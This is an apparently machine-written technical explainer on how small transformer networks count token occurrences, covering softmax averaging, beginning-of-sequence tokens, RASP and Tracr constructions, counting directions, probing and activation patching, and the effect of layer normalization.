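# How small transformers represent token counts and histograms

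## The counting task and what it means to represent a count

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and computes an output at each position, using an operation called attention to mix in information from the other positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and almost every large language model now uses some version of it.

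Researchers can rarely tell from a trained transformer's weights how it arrives at an answer. One way to make progress is to train a very small transformer on a task simple enough that people can write down several correct algorithms in advance, then check which of them, if any, the network follows. Counting how often each token occurs is such a task. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2025) chose it in *Counting in Small Transformers* because it requires comparing tokens to see which are the same and aggregating the matches into a count. They found that even language models with up to 8 billion parameters did not solve it reliably without writing out intermediate steps.

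To answer correctly, a network must have an internal quantity that differs between an input with three copies of a token and one with four. That quantity can take several forms, and the form affects how large the network has to be and which inputs it gets wrong.

### Three versions of the task

In the histogram task, the network outputs, for each position, how often that position's token occurs in the whole input. For the input [A,B,D,D,B,B] the correct output is [1,3,2,2,3,3]. The task goes back to *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021), which gives the example of turning the letters of "hello" into [1,1,2,2,1].

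Query count asks for a single number, the count of the last token. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, write it as

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}[t_i = t_n],$$

where $n$ is the input length, $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. The answer is at least one, since the last token counts itself.

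The other task, most frequent element, asks for the largest count of any token in the input. For [B,B,A,B,D,D], the query count is 2 and the largest count is 3. To find the query count, the network can ignore every token that differs from the last one, but to find the largest count, it has to keep track of all the token types before taking the maximum.

Both are harder than retrieval because a count depends on every matching token. Retrieval needs only one, which a single attention head can find and copy from a context of any length, as Yehudai and colleagues point out.

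### The parts of a one-layer transformer

The network first converts each token to its embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers stored in a table with one entry for each of the $m$ token types. Training sets these vectors along with the other weights. An embedding does not depend on the token's position, so models that need word order add a positional encoding, a second vector that depends only on position. The counts in a histogram do not depend on order, so Behrens and colleagues leave out the positional encoding.

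Attention comes next. For positions $i$ and $j$ with vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, the network computes a score $s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)/\sqrt{d}$ from two learned matrices. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, and the weights combine the vectors $W_V x_j$ into an output:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}\, W_V x_j .$$

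The weight $a_{ij}$ is the share of position $i$'s attention that goes to position $j$, and for each $i$ the shares sum to one. Larger models run several of these operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. One head is enough for much of the research on counting.

The layer adds the output $o_i$ to $x_i$, so position $i$ now holds $x_i + o_i$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It is the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. The addition helps with counting because the token's own embedding stays available after attention has mixed in all the others, so a later step can still look up which token's count the position should report.

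A feed-forward layer then processes each position separately, with the same function everywhere:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2 .$$

The intermediate vector has $p$ components, called hidden units, and the maximum sets the negative ones to zero. In the model of Behrens and colleagues, this function outputs one score for each possible count, and the model predicts the count with the highest score. The network thus treats 3 and 4 as separate classes with no built-in order.

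Most transformers also contain layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's components, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Doubling a vector leaves its normalized form almost unchanged. A network with this step must therefore pass on a count through the size of one component relative to the rest, because normalization removes information about the vector's overall length. Behrens and colleagues leave normalization out of their equations. Yehudai and colleagues omit it from their proofs but keep it in the networks they train.

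### Why averaging loses the count

Because softmax weights sum to one, attention returns a weighted average, and an average does not depend on how many items went into it. Yehudai and colleagues show the consequence by writing an input out twice, so that $t_1,\dots,t_n$ becomes $t_1,\dots,t_n,t_1,\dots,t_n$. Every count doubles. The scores between tokens stay as they were, and each now occurs twice in the numerator and twice in the denominator:

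$$o_i = \frac{2\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}\, W_V x_j}{2\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}} = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}\, W_V x_j}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}} .$$

The factor of two cancels, so the attention output at position $i$ is the same as before. It is added to the same embedding, and the feed-forward layer receives only this sum, so its output is the same too. Adding layers doesn't help, because each one also receives two copies of what it would have received for the short input. The network therefore gives the same answer to both inputs and must be wrong on at least one.

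A transformer without positional encodings can use the proportions of tokens in its input, but not their absolute counts. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, proved that such a network gives identical outputs for any two inputs that contain each token in the same proportion. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, use the strings "10" and "1100" as their example. Pérez and colleagues showed that the network therefore cannot decide whether the number of *a*'s is even, but can decide whether there are more *a*'s than *b*'s, because that comparison needs only proportions.

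The argument depends on conditions that a designer can remove, such as varying input length. Behrens and colleagues use inputs of a fixed length, ten tokens in their main experiments, where a share of 0.3 always means a count of three. Their networks can therefore succeed with proportions alone, so high accuracy at a fixed length is not evidence of a count that would carry over to other lengths.

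Position information also breaks the symmetry. If one position is marked 1 and the rest 0, the average over the whole input is $1/n$, and its reciprocal is the length $n$. Multiplying the length by a token's proportion gives its count. A beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a fixed extra token in front of every input, works in a related way. There is still only one BOS token when the rest of the input doubles, so the share of attention it receives can fall as the count rises. Behrens and colleagues also study attention without softmax. This form of attention adds instead of averaging, so it does not have this problem.

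Language models usually have a causal mask, which restricts each position to itself and earlier ones. In a single masked layer, the last position still averages over the whole doubled input, so query count fails as before. Deeper masked networks can avoid this failure because the two copies of a token now have different prefixes. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) gives a construction that marks the first position without a BOS token. The average of the embeddings so far equals the token's own embedding only at that position, provided that the embeddings are distinct and of equal length and that the first two tokens differ. If all the tokens are the same, every average is the same vector at every depth, and the network produces the same output for three copies as for four.

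### Programs as hypotheses about a network

Weiss and colleagues designed RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Its *select* operation takes a list of keys, a list of queries and a condition, and returns a table of true and false entries with one row per query. With keys [0,1,2], queries [1,2,3] and the condition "key is less than query", the first row is true in one column, the second in two and the third in all three. The *aggregate* operation takes such a table and a list of numbers, and averages the numbers in the true columns of each row. Applied to the table above and [10,20,30], it gives [10,15,20]. Select corresponds to the attention pattern, aggregate to the weighted average, and element-by-element arithmetic to the feed-forward layer. For the histogram task, selecting on equal tokens in [A,B,D,D,B,B] gives the second position a row with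 three true entries, one for each B. Aggregate returns only averages, so recovering the count from this row takes another short program, *selector_width*.

A RASP program describes what a network could compute. Its intermediate results can also be read as predictions about what a particular trained network does compute. Each select corresponds to an expected attention pattern in a certain layer, and each arithmetic step to a value that should then be present in the residual stream. Weiss and colleagues compared such predictions with trained networks. Their program for reversing a sequence needs two layers. The first computes the input length by attending evenly to all positions, and the second attends to the opposite end. A network of that size reached 99.99% test accuracy, but only its second layer matched the program. Its first layer favoured the last position and apparently obtained the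 length in some other way, which test accuracy alone would not have revealed.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, work in the opposite direction, deriving the program from the trained weights. They delete the parts of the network that have little causal effect and treat what remains as faithful if it reproduces all of the original network's scored predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

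### Four candidate encodings

The token B appears three times in [A,B,D,D,B,B], so its count is $k = 3$. A reciprocal encoding represents this count as a number close to $1/(k+1)$ or $1/k$, here 0.25 or 0.33. A counting direction is a direction in activation space, the space of the network's internal vectors, along which the magnitude rises linearly with $k$. A frequency vector has one component per token type, which holds that type's count or share of the input. For the types A to D, it would be (1,3,0,2) or the same numbers divided by six. One-hot count features consist of one feature for each possible count, and only the feature for the true count is active, here the third.

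These encodings can coexist in one network. Attention produces shares, and the output layer of a histogram model produces a score for each class, so a count may well start out as a reciprocal and end up close to one-hot. A claim about how a network encodes counts therefore has to specify where in the network it holds.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple model trained to predict a variable, here the count, from a network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general procedure. The researcher leaves the trained network unchanged, records its activation vector $h$ at a chosen layer for many inputs, labels each vector with the variable's value, and fits the probe to these pairs.

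A probe that suits one encoding of a count can miss another. A linear regression probe predicts the count as a number, $\hat{k} = w\cdot h + b$, with $w$ and $b$ chosen to minimize the squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. A linear classifier probe computes a score for every possible count and picks the highest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, gives its form as $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$. Adding a hidden layer makes the probe nonlinear, so it may recover information that no linear map can. Nearest-centroid classification averages the recorded vectors for each count and assigns a new vector to the closest average. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to measure how well a language model's activations separate one count from the next.

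Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present. The probe is trained separately from the network, as Belinkov stresses, and probing does not test whether the network's output depends on what the probe found. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated the problem in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using synthetic data in which one property was noise unrelated to the task. Their probes still recovered that property well above chance.

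To learn what a network uses, a researcher has to change something inside it. Ablation overwrites an activation with an uninformative value. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish zero ablation, which inserts zeros, from mean ablation, which inserts the average over a dataset. They consider mean ablation slightly better justified because zero has no special meaning for most activations. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on a source input, saves an activation, then runs the network on a second input with the saved value in place of the original and looks at how the output changes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats "interchange intervention" as another name for activation patching.

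The direction of the copy affects the conclusion. Copying an activation from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether it is necessary. If two components each carry the count and either alone is enough for the behaviour, corrupting one at a time changes nothing, and a researcher who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that neither carries the count.

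A patching test of the counting direction would overwrite only the component of the residual stream along that direction. Suppose a researcher instead copies the entire residual stream at the second position, after attention, from one run of a one-layer model into another. The source input is [A,B,D,D,B,B], where B occurs three times, and the second input is [A,B,D,D,B,A], where B occurs twice. The answer must change from 2 to 3 because the feed-forward layer receives only the copied vector. This would happen however the model encoded the count, so the result isn't evidence for any particular encoding.

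In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) applied linear probes and activation patching to a 12-layer vision transformer that counts up to ten black shapes in an image with 100% accuracy. In the final layers, probes read the total count from the image patches that contain shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet patching those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate, but patching could switch the answer between 1 and 2. With three or four shapes, patching the middle layers moved the answer towards the count in the source image but often stopped short of it, so those activations evidently influence the answer without holding an exact copy of the count.

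## Reading a count from attention to the first token

RASP's selector_width program recovers the number of matches from an average, using a marker that is 1 at the first position and 0 everywhere else. The marker's average over any set of positions that includes the first is one divided by the size of the set.

### The selector_width program

Weiss and colleagues write the BOS token as § and place it at position 0. In the input "§aabbaabb", the letter "a" stands at positions 1, 2, 5 and 6. For the first "a", selector_width starts from the row of the selection table that marks these four positions, then takes four steps:

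1. Add position 0 to the row, which now marks positions 0, 1, 2, 5 and 6.
2. Average the marker over the row. One of the five entries is 1, so the result is 1/5.
3. Take the reciprocal, 5.
4. Subtract one for the BOS token, which leaves the count, 4.

With $k$ matches, the average in step 2 is $1/(k+1)$. In a transformer, a single attention head performs the first two steps by spreading its attention evenly over the matching tokens and the BOS token, so the BOS token's attention weight is $1/(k+1)$. The feed-forward layer does the rest using only this weight. *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* (2024), an earlier version of the paper by Behrens and colleagues, introduces the term relation-based counting for methods of this kind, in which attention compares tokens pairwise and the feed-forward layer reads a single number. Weiss and colleagues trained a one-head network on histograms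 with a BOS token, and it developed the same attention pattern.

The program also works for rows without a match, where only position 0 is left, so the average is 1 and the count is 0. An ordinary token in the histogram task always matches itself, but rows without a match do occur in sorting, where a program counts how many numbers are smaller than a given one.

Without a BOS token, position 0 holds an ordinary token that may itself be a match. In "aabbaabb", for example, position 0 holds an "a". For each "b", there are four matches plus position 0, so the average is 1/5 and the result is still 4. For each "a", position 0 is already one of the four matches, so the average is 1/4 and the result is 3, which is one too low.

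Weiss and colleagues correct this with a second table, which selects position 0 only where it matches. Averaging the marker over this table gives 1 for each "a". For each "b" the row is empty, so aggregate returns a default value of 0. Adding this to the result from the first table gives 4 in both cases. Each table is a separate attention pattern, and a head produces only one, so the program needs two heads. The first table alone would not be enough, because an average of 1/4 can mean either four matches that include the first token or three that don't.

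### What softmax changes

RASP gives unselected positions a weight of exactly zero. Softmax cannot do that. Suppose the BOS token and every matching token have an attention score that is higher than the score of the other tokens by $b$. If $n$ tokens follow the BOS token and $k$ of them match, the BOS weight is

$$a_{\text{BOS}} = \frac{e^{b}}{(k+1)\,e^{b} + (n-k)} = \frac{1}{(k+1) + (n-k)\,e^{-b}} .$$

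The term $(n-k)e^{-b}$ is the attention that leaks to non-matching tokens, measured in units of one matching token. For $n = 10$, the formula gives these BOS weights:

| Score gap | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b=1$ | 0.188 | 0.168 | 0.128 | 0.091 |
| $b=3$ | 0.408 | 0.294 | 0.160 | 0.091 |
| $b=10$ | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.091 |

At $b=10$ the weights agree with $1/(k+1)$ to three decimals. At $b=1$, steps 3 and 4 of the program fail. A token that occurs once gives the BOS token a weight of 0.188, and $1/0.188 - 1$ is 4.3 instead of 1, because the nine other tokens together receive as much attention as 3.3 matching ones. Rounding to the nearest integer gives the correct count only if this excess is below one half. For $n = 10$ this requires a gap above $\log 18 \approx 2.9$, and the required gap grows logarithmically with $n$.

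Even so, a small gap does not destroy the count. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\frac{1}{a_{\text{BOS}}} = (1-e^{-b})\,k + 1 + n\,e^{-b},$$

so for a fixed $n$ the reciprocal of the weight rises linearly with $k$ whenever $b$ is positive. Each count from 1 to 10 still has its own BOS weight. The weights just lie closer together, between 0.188 and 0.091 instead of between 0.5 and 0.091, and a later layer needs a different rule to decode them. That rule depends on $n$, so with a small gap it gives wrong counts at other input lengths.

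Behrens and colleagues build a histogram network with a gap of this size. The BOS token and the matching tokens score 1 and all others score 0, so $b=1$ and the BOS weights are those in the first row of the table. A single hidden unit in the feed-forward layer then has the value $a_{\text{BOS}}(m-1)+1$, where $m$ is the number of token types. This is the weighted average of a quantity that equals $m$ at the BOS token and 1 at every other token. With ten token types, it falls from 2.69 for a count of one to 1.82 for a count of ten. The value is always positive, so the step that sets negative values to zero doesn't change it, and it stays linear in the BOS weight.

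The BOS token also removes a difficulty that does not appear in RASP. The first step of selector_width marks a position if it matches *or* if it is position 0. RASP lets a program combine two such conditions freely. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights, and proves that a single head cannot in general implement such an "or" when the two conditions depend on separate parts of the vectors.

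The reason is that scores add up. Suppose there is no BOS token, and the head gives position 0 a bonus of $b$ so that it draws as much attention as a match. If the token there is also a match, it gets $b$ twice, for a total of $2b$. If $b$ is large, position 0 then takes nearly all the attention, and the weight no longer depends visibly on the count. If position 0 holds a BOS token instead, it never gets both bonuses when the head is counting an ordinary token, because the BOS token matches only itself.

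### Reading the count from the query token's own weight

Yehudai and colleagues' CountAttend construction solves query count without a BOS token. The last token always matches itself, so it can serve as the reference position instead.

The last token gives a high score to every token identical to itself and a low score to the rest. If it occurs $k$ times, each copy, including the last token itself, receives about $1/k$ of the attention. A positional encoding marks the last position with a component that is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. After attention, this component equals the last token's weight on itself, about $1/k$. In [B,B,A,B,D,D], the last D attends to the two D's with weight 0.5 each, so the marked component is 0.5, and the feed-forward layer has to turn this into 2. No subtraction is needed because the last token is one of the tokens being counted.

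With a score gap of $b$, the exact weight is $1/(k+(n-k)e^{-b})$. Yehudai and colleagues keep the leak term, $(n-k)e^{-b}$, below one half by requiring a gap of at least $\log(2n)$, about 5.3 for an input of 100 tokens. The scores have to be even larger if the embeddings of different tokens overlap, because overlap raises the scores of non-matching tokens and narrows the gap.

CountAttend does not directly extend to the histogram task, where every position would have to pick out its own weight from all the others. The marker at the last position lets only the last token do this, so extending the method this way would require $n$ separate markers. A single BOS token works for every position, since each one can read off how much attention it gives to that token.

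### Turning the reciprocal into a count

In CountAttend, the feed-forward layer has to output the count $k$ as a number, which means computing $1/x$ from $x = 1/k$. Yehudai and colleagues do this with four hidden units per count. Together they produce a function that equals $k$ between $1/(k+\tfrac12)$ and $1/(k-\tfrac12)$ and is zero elsewhere, except on two steep edges. For $k=4$ the interval runs from 0.222 to 0.286. An input of 0.25 falls inside it, so the function for $k=4$ gives 4 and the functions for all other counts give 0.

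Covering every count up to $n$ takes $4n$ hidden units. The width of the intervals also shrinks roughly as $1/k^2$. At $k=100$ the interval is about 0.0001 wide, so a function that rises to 100 within a fraction of that width has a slope of more than a million.

Yehudai and colleagues argue in Lemma 4.4 that any ReLU network, which sets negative hidden values to zero, needs a width of order $n$ to approximate $1/x$ on the range from $1/n$ to 1 well enough to tell counts apart. Given a single number as input, such a network computes a function made of straight pieces. With one hidden layer, each hidden unit can add at most one bend. In the proof, they assert that no straight line can stay within one half of the correct answer over four consecutive counts, so the function must bend at least once every few counts.

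That second step does not hold. The line $12.5 - 36x$ covers six consecutive counts:

| Count | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12.5-36x$ at $x=1/k$ | 3.5 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 7.36 | 8 | 8.5 |

Every value is within one half of the count, which is the tolerance the proof allows. In general, one line can cover all the counts from $j$ to $k$ if $\sqrt{k}-\sqrt{j}$ is at most 1. A piecewise linear function that bends at $x = 1/4, 1/9, 1/16$ and so on, and equals $r^2-\tfrac12$ at each $x=1/r^2$, therefore stays within one half of $1/x$. It has nine straight pieces for $n=100$, and a few more would remove the ties at exactly one half. The width needed to recover counts by rounding thus grows as $\sqrt{n}$.

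Order $n$ is correct under the stricter requirement that the output equal $k$ exactly. Each straight piece can then pass through at most two of the points $(1/k, k)$, because they lie on a curve that always bends the same way, so at least $n/2$ pieces are needed. Under either requirement, a feed-forward layer of fixed width fails once inputs are long enough, so the conclusion Yehudai and colleagues draw for CountAttend holds despite the error.

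Behrens and colleagues nevertheless need only one hidden unit. Their network doesn't output the count as a number but picks the highest of $n$ scores, one per count, an operation known as argmax. Each score is a linear function of the hidden unit's value $z$, with its own slope and intercept. Let $z_k$ be the value of the hidden unit when the count is $k$. One choice of scores that works is

$$S_k(z) = 2 z_k z - z_k^2 = z^2 - (z-z_k)^2 .$$

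The term $z^2$ is the same for every count, so the count whose $z_k$ is closest to $z$ gets the highest score. If $z$ is the BOS weight from the first row of the softmax table, the boundary between a count of one and a count of two is 0.178, halfway between 0.188 and 0.168. The same method divides the range of any scalar that steadily rises or falls with the count into $n$ intervals. It never computes a reciprocal, and it still works when a gap of $b=1$ moves the weights far from $1/(k+1)$.

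The two results are compatible because they concern different outputs. When the network has to output the number $k$, every bend in the function must come from a hidden unit. In the histogram network, argmax supplies the bends, since the maximum of $n$ straight lines is a function with up to $n$ straight pieces. The histogram network can therefore give correct answers without containing any quantity equal to $k$. Longer inputs instead require a larger output layer, which needs a slope and an intercept for every possible count. The hidden width of a counting network therefore means little without knowing its output format.

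Using a single hidden unit requires precision, however, because with the scores above, the correct count's score exceeds its neighbour's by $(z_k - z_{k+1})^2$. For $n=10$ and $b=1$, with the BOS weight as $z$, this difference is 0.0004 between counts of one and two but only 0.00003 between nine and ten. Argmax picks the right answer however small the difference is, but training usually favours assigning the correct class a high probability, and differences this small would make the ten probabilities nearly equal. The network therefore has to enlarge them, either with large output weights or with a wider score gap in attention.

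### How Tracr stores the count

Tracr, the compiler of Lindner and colleagues, converts the reciprocal into one-hot count features. Its built-in selector_width operation uses one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. In the attention layer, selected positions and the BOS token have a score of 1 and all others a score of 0. The compiler multiplies these scores by 100. This makes the gap $b=100$, so each non-matching token receives less than $10^{-43}$ times as much attention as a match, and the BOS weight is almost exactly $1/(k+1)$.

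Tracr's feed-forward layers sort a numerical input into buckets, which is possible because the compiler works out in advance which values each variable can take. A count over at most $n$ tokens lies between 0 and $n$, so the BOS weight can only be $1, 1/2, 1/3$ and so on down to $1/(n+1)$. The first half of the feed-forward layer finds the bucket, and the second half writes the corresponding result. In [A,B,D,D,B,B] with a BOS token in front, each B gives the BOS token a weight of 0.25. The nearest other possible weights are 0.2 and 0.333, so a bucket from 0.225 to 0.292 identifies the count as 3.

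By default, Tracr stores every variable as a one-hot vector. For inputs of up to six tokens, the count occupies seven components of the residual stream, one for each value from 0 to 6.

The sorting program that Lindner and colleagues compile shows why this form is useful. Its first layer counts, for each number, how many numbers in the input are smaller, which gives the number's position in the sorted output. In [30,10,20], one number is smaller than 20, so 20 belongs at position 1, counting from 0. The second attention layer then has to match this count with a position. Attention scores are products of vectors, and the product of two one-hot vectors is 1 if they represent the same value and 0 otherwise. If the count and the position were each stored as a single number, their product would be largest for the last position, whatever the count.

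One-hot features need $n+1$ dimensions, where a single number needs one, and a wide feed-forward layer to produce them. Each feature has to rise from 0 to 1 and fall back again between neighbouring values of the BOS weight, so the number of bends, and therefore of hidden units, grows in proportion to $n$. Argmax doesn't need this wide layer because the scores it compares can overlap, as long as the correct count has the highest score.

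A RASP program can instead mark a variable as numerical, and Tracr then stores its value as the magnitude along one dedicated direction. Lindner and colleagues use this form in their main example, which they describe as counting tokens, to compute the share of "x" tokens seen so far. For the input "xacx", the values are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The attention layer writes these averages directly into one dimension, and no later layer has to invert them because the program computes proportions, not counts. To get an absolute number, the compiler has to use the attention weight on BOS. Tracr's code does this even for the length of the input, which it computes by applying selector_width to a table in which every entry is true.

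Tracr also uses the BOS token outside counting, to handle rows of a RASP table that have no true entries. Softmax attention weights sum to 1 even for such a row, so for ordinary selections the compiler can give the BOS token a score of ½, between the 0 of unselected positions and the 1 of selected ones. After the scores are multiplied by 100, the BOS token receives almost all the attention if nothing else is selected and almost none otherwise.

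Attention to a BOS token in a trained network is therefore weak evidence of counting by itself. A head that uses the token as a fallback gives it a weight near 0 or 1, whereas a counting head gives it less weight with each added match. Weiss and colleagues raise the same ambiguity for BERT, a language model in which some heads attend heavily to separator tokens. Other researchers had suggested that these heads were doing nothing when they did this. Weiss and colleagues propose that separators may also provide the neutral position that counting needs, but they did not test this in BERT.

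## A single counting direction and a stored frequency for every token

Relation-based counting needs a BOS token only because softmax turns sums into averages. Without softmax, attention adds up the matches, and the count can appear as the magnitude along one direction. With softmax and no BOS token, the average still contains the share of every token type, and the feed-forward layer can extract the relevant one. Behrens and colleagues give explicit weights for both cases. The weights are simplest when all $m$ token types have orthonormal embeddings, which are vectors of length one at right angles to each other. A space of $d$ dimensions can contain at most $d$ such vectors, so this requires $d \ge m$.

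### A shared vector in every embedding

Let $e_1,\dots,e_m$ be orthonormal vectors, one for each token type. To create a counting direction, the construction adds the same vector $v$ to all of them, so that the embedding of type $t$ is

$$x_t = e_t + v, \qquad v = e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_m .$$

Attention uses the scores themselves as weights. With $W_Q$ and $W_K$ chosen to cancel the factor $\sqrt{d}$, and $W_V$ leaving the embeddings unchanged, the score between tokens of types $s$ and $t$ is

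$$x_s\cdot x_t = e_s\cdot e_t + e_s\cdot v + v\cdot e_t + v\cdot v = \mathbb{I}[s=t] + 1 + 1 + m .$$

A matching token therefore gets a weight of $m+3$ and any other token a weight of $m+2$. Now take the direction $w = v/(m+1)$. Every embedding has the same component along it, $w\cdot x_t = 1$, so reading the attention output along $w$ adds up the weights. The residual connection contributes one more, for the position's own embedding:

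$$w\cdot(x_i + o_i) = 1 + k(m+3) + (n-k)(m+2) = k + 1 + n(m+2).$$

For [A,B,D,D,B,B] with the four token types A to D, the reading is 38 at the A, 39 at each D and 40 at each B. The reading rises by one per match, and a single hidden unit with a bias of $-37$ turns it into the count.

With $m=32$ and $n=10$, the reading is $341 + k$, so counts from one to ten give readings from 342 to 351. Neighbouring counts differ by only one, while the constant is 341. A bias can subtract this constant in exact arithmetic, but rounding can erase the difference between counts. The number format bfloat16, common in machine learning, has eight significant bits and cannot represent odd integers between 256 and 512, so storing the reading in this format would make some neighbouring counts indistinguishable. The constant also depends on the input length. One additional non-matching token raises the reading by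 34, more than the whole range of counts, so a bias fitted to inputs of ten tokens gives wrong counts for inputs of eleven.

These problems come from the particular weights, not from using a counting direction. Suppose the embeddings are just $e_t$, without the shared vector. Matching tokens then get a weight of one and all others a weight of zero, so attention returns $k\,e_t$ and the residual stream holds $(k+1)\,e_t$. Since $v\cdot e_t = 1$ for every type, the reading along $v$ is $k+1$, whatever $m$ and $n$ are. For any linearly independent embeddings, there is a vector whose dot product with each of them is one. An explicit shared component is more useful when token types outnumber dimensions, because such a vector may not exist.

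*Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* also describes a variant that puts the shared part of each embedding in a separate coordinate of size $\alpha$. If the rest of each embedding is orthonormal, every score rises by $\alpha^2$, and the reading after division by $\alpha$ is $k+1+n\alpha^2$. For $\alpha=1$ and $n=10$, the constant term is 11 instead of 341. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces it further but also shrinks the coordinate that carries the count, so a later layer has to amplify that coordinate.

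The large shared vector has a side effect. In the six-token example the weights are 7 and 6, so attention comes close to adding up all the tokens equally. The residual stream at a B is

$$4e_B + 6\,(e_A + 3e_B + 2e_D) + 40v .$$

The expression in brackets is the full histogram, so one network can contain both a counting direction and a frequency vector at the same position. A probe might find either, although the hidden unit uses only the counting direction.

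### A BOS token without softmax

Behrens and colleagues also combine attention without softmax with a BOS token. Ordinary tokens have the embeddings $e_t$, and the BOS token has their sum, $v$, so its score with every ordinary token is one. Attention returns $v + k\,e_t$, the residual connection adds $e_t$, and the component along $v$ is

$$v\cdot\big(v + (k+1)\,e_t\big) = m + k + 1 .$$

To turn this into $k$, the hidden unit needs a bias of $-(m+1)$, or $-33$ for 32 token types. This bias does not depend on $n$, so the same hidden unit works at any input length. The appendix of *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* gives the bias as $-m$, which would make every count one too high. The BOS token contributes only the constant $m$, and without it the reading would already be $k+1$.

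### Why softmax removes a shared direction

Softmax makes the attention weights sum to one. If every token has a component of one along $w$, then

$$w\cdot o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,(w\cdot x_j) = \sum_j a_{ij} = 1 .$$

For every input and every count, averaging leaves whatever all tokens have in common unchanged, so that shared part can't encode a count.

The attention weights still depend on the count. If softmax receives the scores 7 and 6 from the example, the A gives 35% of its attention to itself, each D gives 58% to the two D's, and each B gives 73% to the three B's. These differences appear along $e_A$, $e_D$ and $e_B$, so the direction is different for each token type.

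No other single direction can replace the shared one. In a fixed-length input of only A's and B's, replacing a B with an A raises the average along any direction where A has the larger component. The reading at the A's therefore rises with the number of A's, while the reading at the B's falls as the number of B's grows. A network with one hidden unit assigns counts to readings in the same order for every token, so it cannot count both A and B correctly. If the two components are equal, the reading does not change. A BOS token solves the problem because an additional match of either type then pulls the average away from the BOS token's component, in the same direction for both.

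Image researchers had described this loss of count information earlier. *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering* (2018) attributes it to any method that normalizes the attention weights to sum to one. That claim is too general, because adding a BOS token preserves the count even when the weights are normalized.

Ouellette, Pfister and Jud (2023), in *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers*, made the same argument for transformers and tested it on grids of coloured cells. For each cell, the model had to output the number of cells of that colour. They trained one-layer models on grids of up to 6×6 cells, so the input length varied and a colour's share of the grid did not determine its count. A standard model reached 32% accuracy on 6×6 grids. A model without softmax and layer normalization reached 100%, even on 20×20 grids.

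The standard model also had a different feed-forward layer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of softmax. The attention weights of the successful model are better evidence of how it counts. In a nine-cell grid, the weights on matching cells added up to 0.23 for colours that occurred once, 0.44 for a colour that occurred twice and 0.70 for one that occurred three times. The total grows in nearly equal steps, as in the constructions without softmax. Softmax attention focused on matching cells would have made all these totals equal to one. But the task had the model write each colour's count into a separate output dimension, so it did not need a direction shared by all colours.

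Some forms of attention also fall between a sum and an average. In *What Softmax Throws Away*, Yu and Ha (2026) keep the exponentials $u_j$ of the attention scores but divide by $(\sum_j u_j^{\,q})^{1/q}$ instead of by their sum. If attention goes only to the $k$ matching tokens, the component along a shared direction is then $k^{1-1/q}$. Softmax is the case $q=1$, where the component is always one. Yu and Ha use $q=1.1$ for models of networks that change over time. At that value, doubling the count makes the component 6.5% larger, so the count is no longer lost, but its signal is weak.

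### What layer normalization does to the magnitude

Layer normalization would destroy the simplest counting direction. Without a shared vector or a BOS token, the residual stream holds only $(k+1)\,e_t$, with no second component to serve as a reference. The BOS variant adds $v$ as a reference, so its residual stream holds $v + (k+1)\,e_t$. This reference is lost if each $e_t$ is one-hot, because $v$ is then a vector of ones, which normalization removes when it subtracts the mean.

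*Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much normalization impairs counting. The model has one attention head and no feed-forward layer or residual connection. It counts the spaces in a text of spaces and letters that ends with a boundary symbol, which acts as a BOS token. To produce the count, the model takes the component of the attention output along a learned vector and rounds it to the nearest integer.

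Without softmax or normalization, each space adds the same vector to the output, so the counts are equally spaced along a ray and the same weights give exact counts at every length. With softmax, the output stays inside the triangle formed by the embeddings of the space, the letter and the boundary symbol. For an input of $k$ spaces and no letters, the output lies on the line from the boundary symbol's embedding to the space's, at a fraction $k/(k+\gamma)$ of the distance, where $\gamma$ is the attention weight of the boundary symbol relative to one space. Each added space moves the output less than the previous one, so no linear readout can be exact.

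Layer normalization after attention puts the counts on an arc instead. In the construction by Shaffy and colleagues, a count of $k$ lies at an angle of $\arctan(\omega k)$, where $\omega$ is the size of one space's contribution relative to that of the boundary symbol. Reading the count from the arc is again inexact, but rounding can correct the error if all the counts lie on a short, nearly straight part of the arc.

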